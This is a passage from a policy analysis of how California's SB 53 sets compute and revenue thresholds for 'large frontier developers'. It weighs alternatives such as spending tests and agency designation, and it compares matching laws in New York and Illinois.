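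A second compute threshold would need no new accounting, and at first it would work as a test of resources. At the earlier estimate of $139 million for 10^26 operations, a run of 10^27 would cost about $1.4 billion. If the price of computation halved every two years, the same run would cost about $350 million in 2030, and passing the threshold would be weaker evidence of a company's resources. The threshold would also miss a laboratory that spent billions on many smaller experiments.

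Designation has a precedent in Europe. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains that the European Commission and its AI Office can place a model that falls below the EU's compute threshold in the stricter category, case by case, based on its capabilities. According to Maldonado, a developer whose model is above the threshold can also rebut the presumption of risk by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

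California would have to give an agency a similar power. The state recently enacted SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models, and those organisations might be able to do the testing. The government would still have to decide which results were bad enough to trigger the heavier duties, and smaller developers would need to submit models for testing before anyone knew whether those duties applied to them.

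The last combination resembles the middle tier of the FRONTIER Act, although that bill uses different amounts and counts them over three years. The combination suits a law meant only for companies with both large sales and large AI budgets. It would not cover a rich laboratory with no product, which is the clearest gap in SB 53's present test.

### Matching laws in New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois now also use California's $500 million test. Maldonado reports that New York's March 2026 amendments replaced its cost-based definitions with California's language. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the law counts a developer's revenue "together with its affiliates" for the preceding calendar year.

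| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Heavier tier | Revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year | Same | Same |
| Affiliates' revenue | Counts | Counts, following California's wording | Counts |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with most duties from 2028 |

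National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* says the three laws differ in "scope, thresholds and mechanics". Their main figures are the same, so any difference in coverage must come from details such as New York's broader definition of a person. The duties differ more clearly. Illinois requires large frontier developers to pay for a yearly independent audit. A company that enters the tier after the audit rules begin has 90 days to arrange its first one. Illinois's fines reach $3 million for repeat violations, so a mistake about affiliates could cost more there than in California.

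Mondaq calls the three laws a de facto national framework. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and published a governance framework designed to meet all three states' requirements. A company can now assess its compute, revenue and affiliates once and apply the result in each state. If California alone changed its test, "large frontier developer" would have two meanings, and companies would need a second set of calculations. The Reason Foundation warned that compliance would become much harder if five or ten more states each wrote their own definition.

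If California replaced revenue with a $1 billion spending test, the software firm from the earlier example, with $600 million in sales and $150 million in AI spending, would leave the state's heavier tier. But the change would give the firm little relief if it also fell under the laws of New York and Illinois, because both would still require a framework and Illinois would require an audit.

California can extend the heavier duties on its own. If it added a spending test and kept the revenue test, a laboratory with no sales and $1.5 billion in AI spending would have to publish a framework, which people in New York and Illinois could also read. Companies already in the heavier tier would not need to do anything new. The extra cost would fall on a few well-funded laboratories and on developers close enough to the spending threshold to need advice about it.

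Section 22757.14 gives the other states' laws no special weight, since its first consideration refers only to international standards and federal rules. The department could still treat the three matching laws as a "widely accepted" national standard, which the section directs it to reflect, and companies that want uniform rules could have said so in their comments. But New York rewrote its law to match California's within months of passing it, and Illinois modeled its law on SB 53, so both states might copy an improved test if California adopted one.
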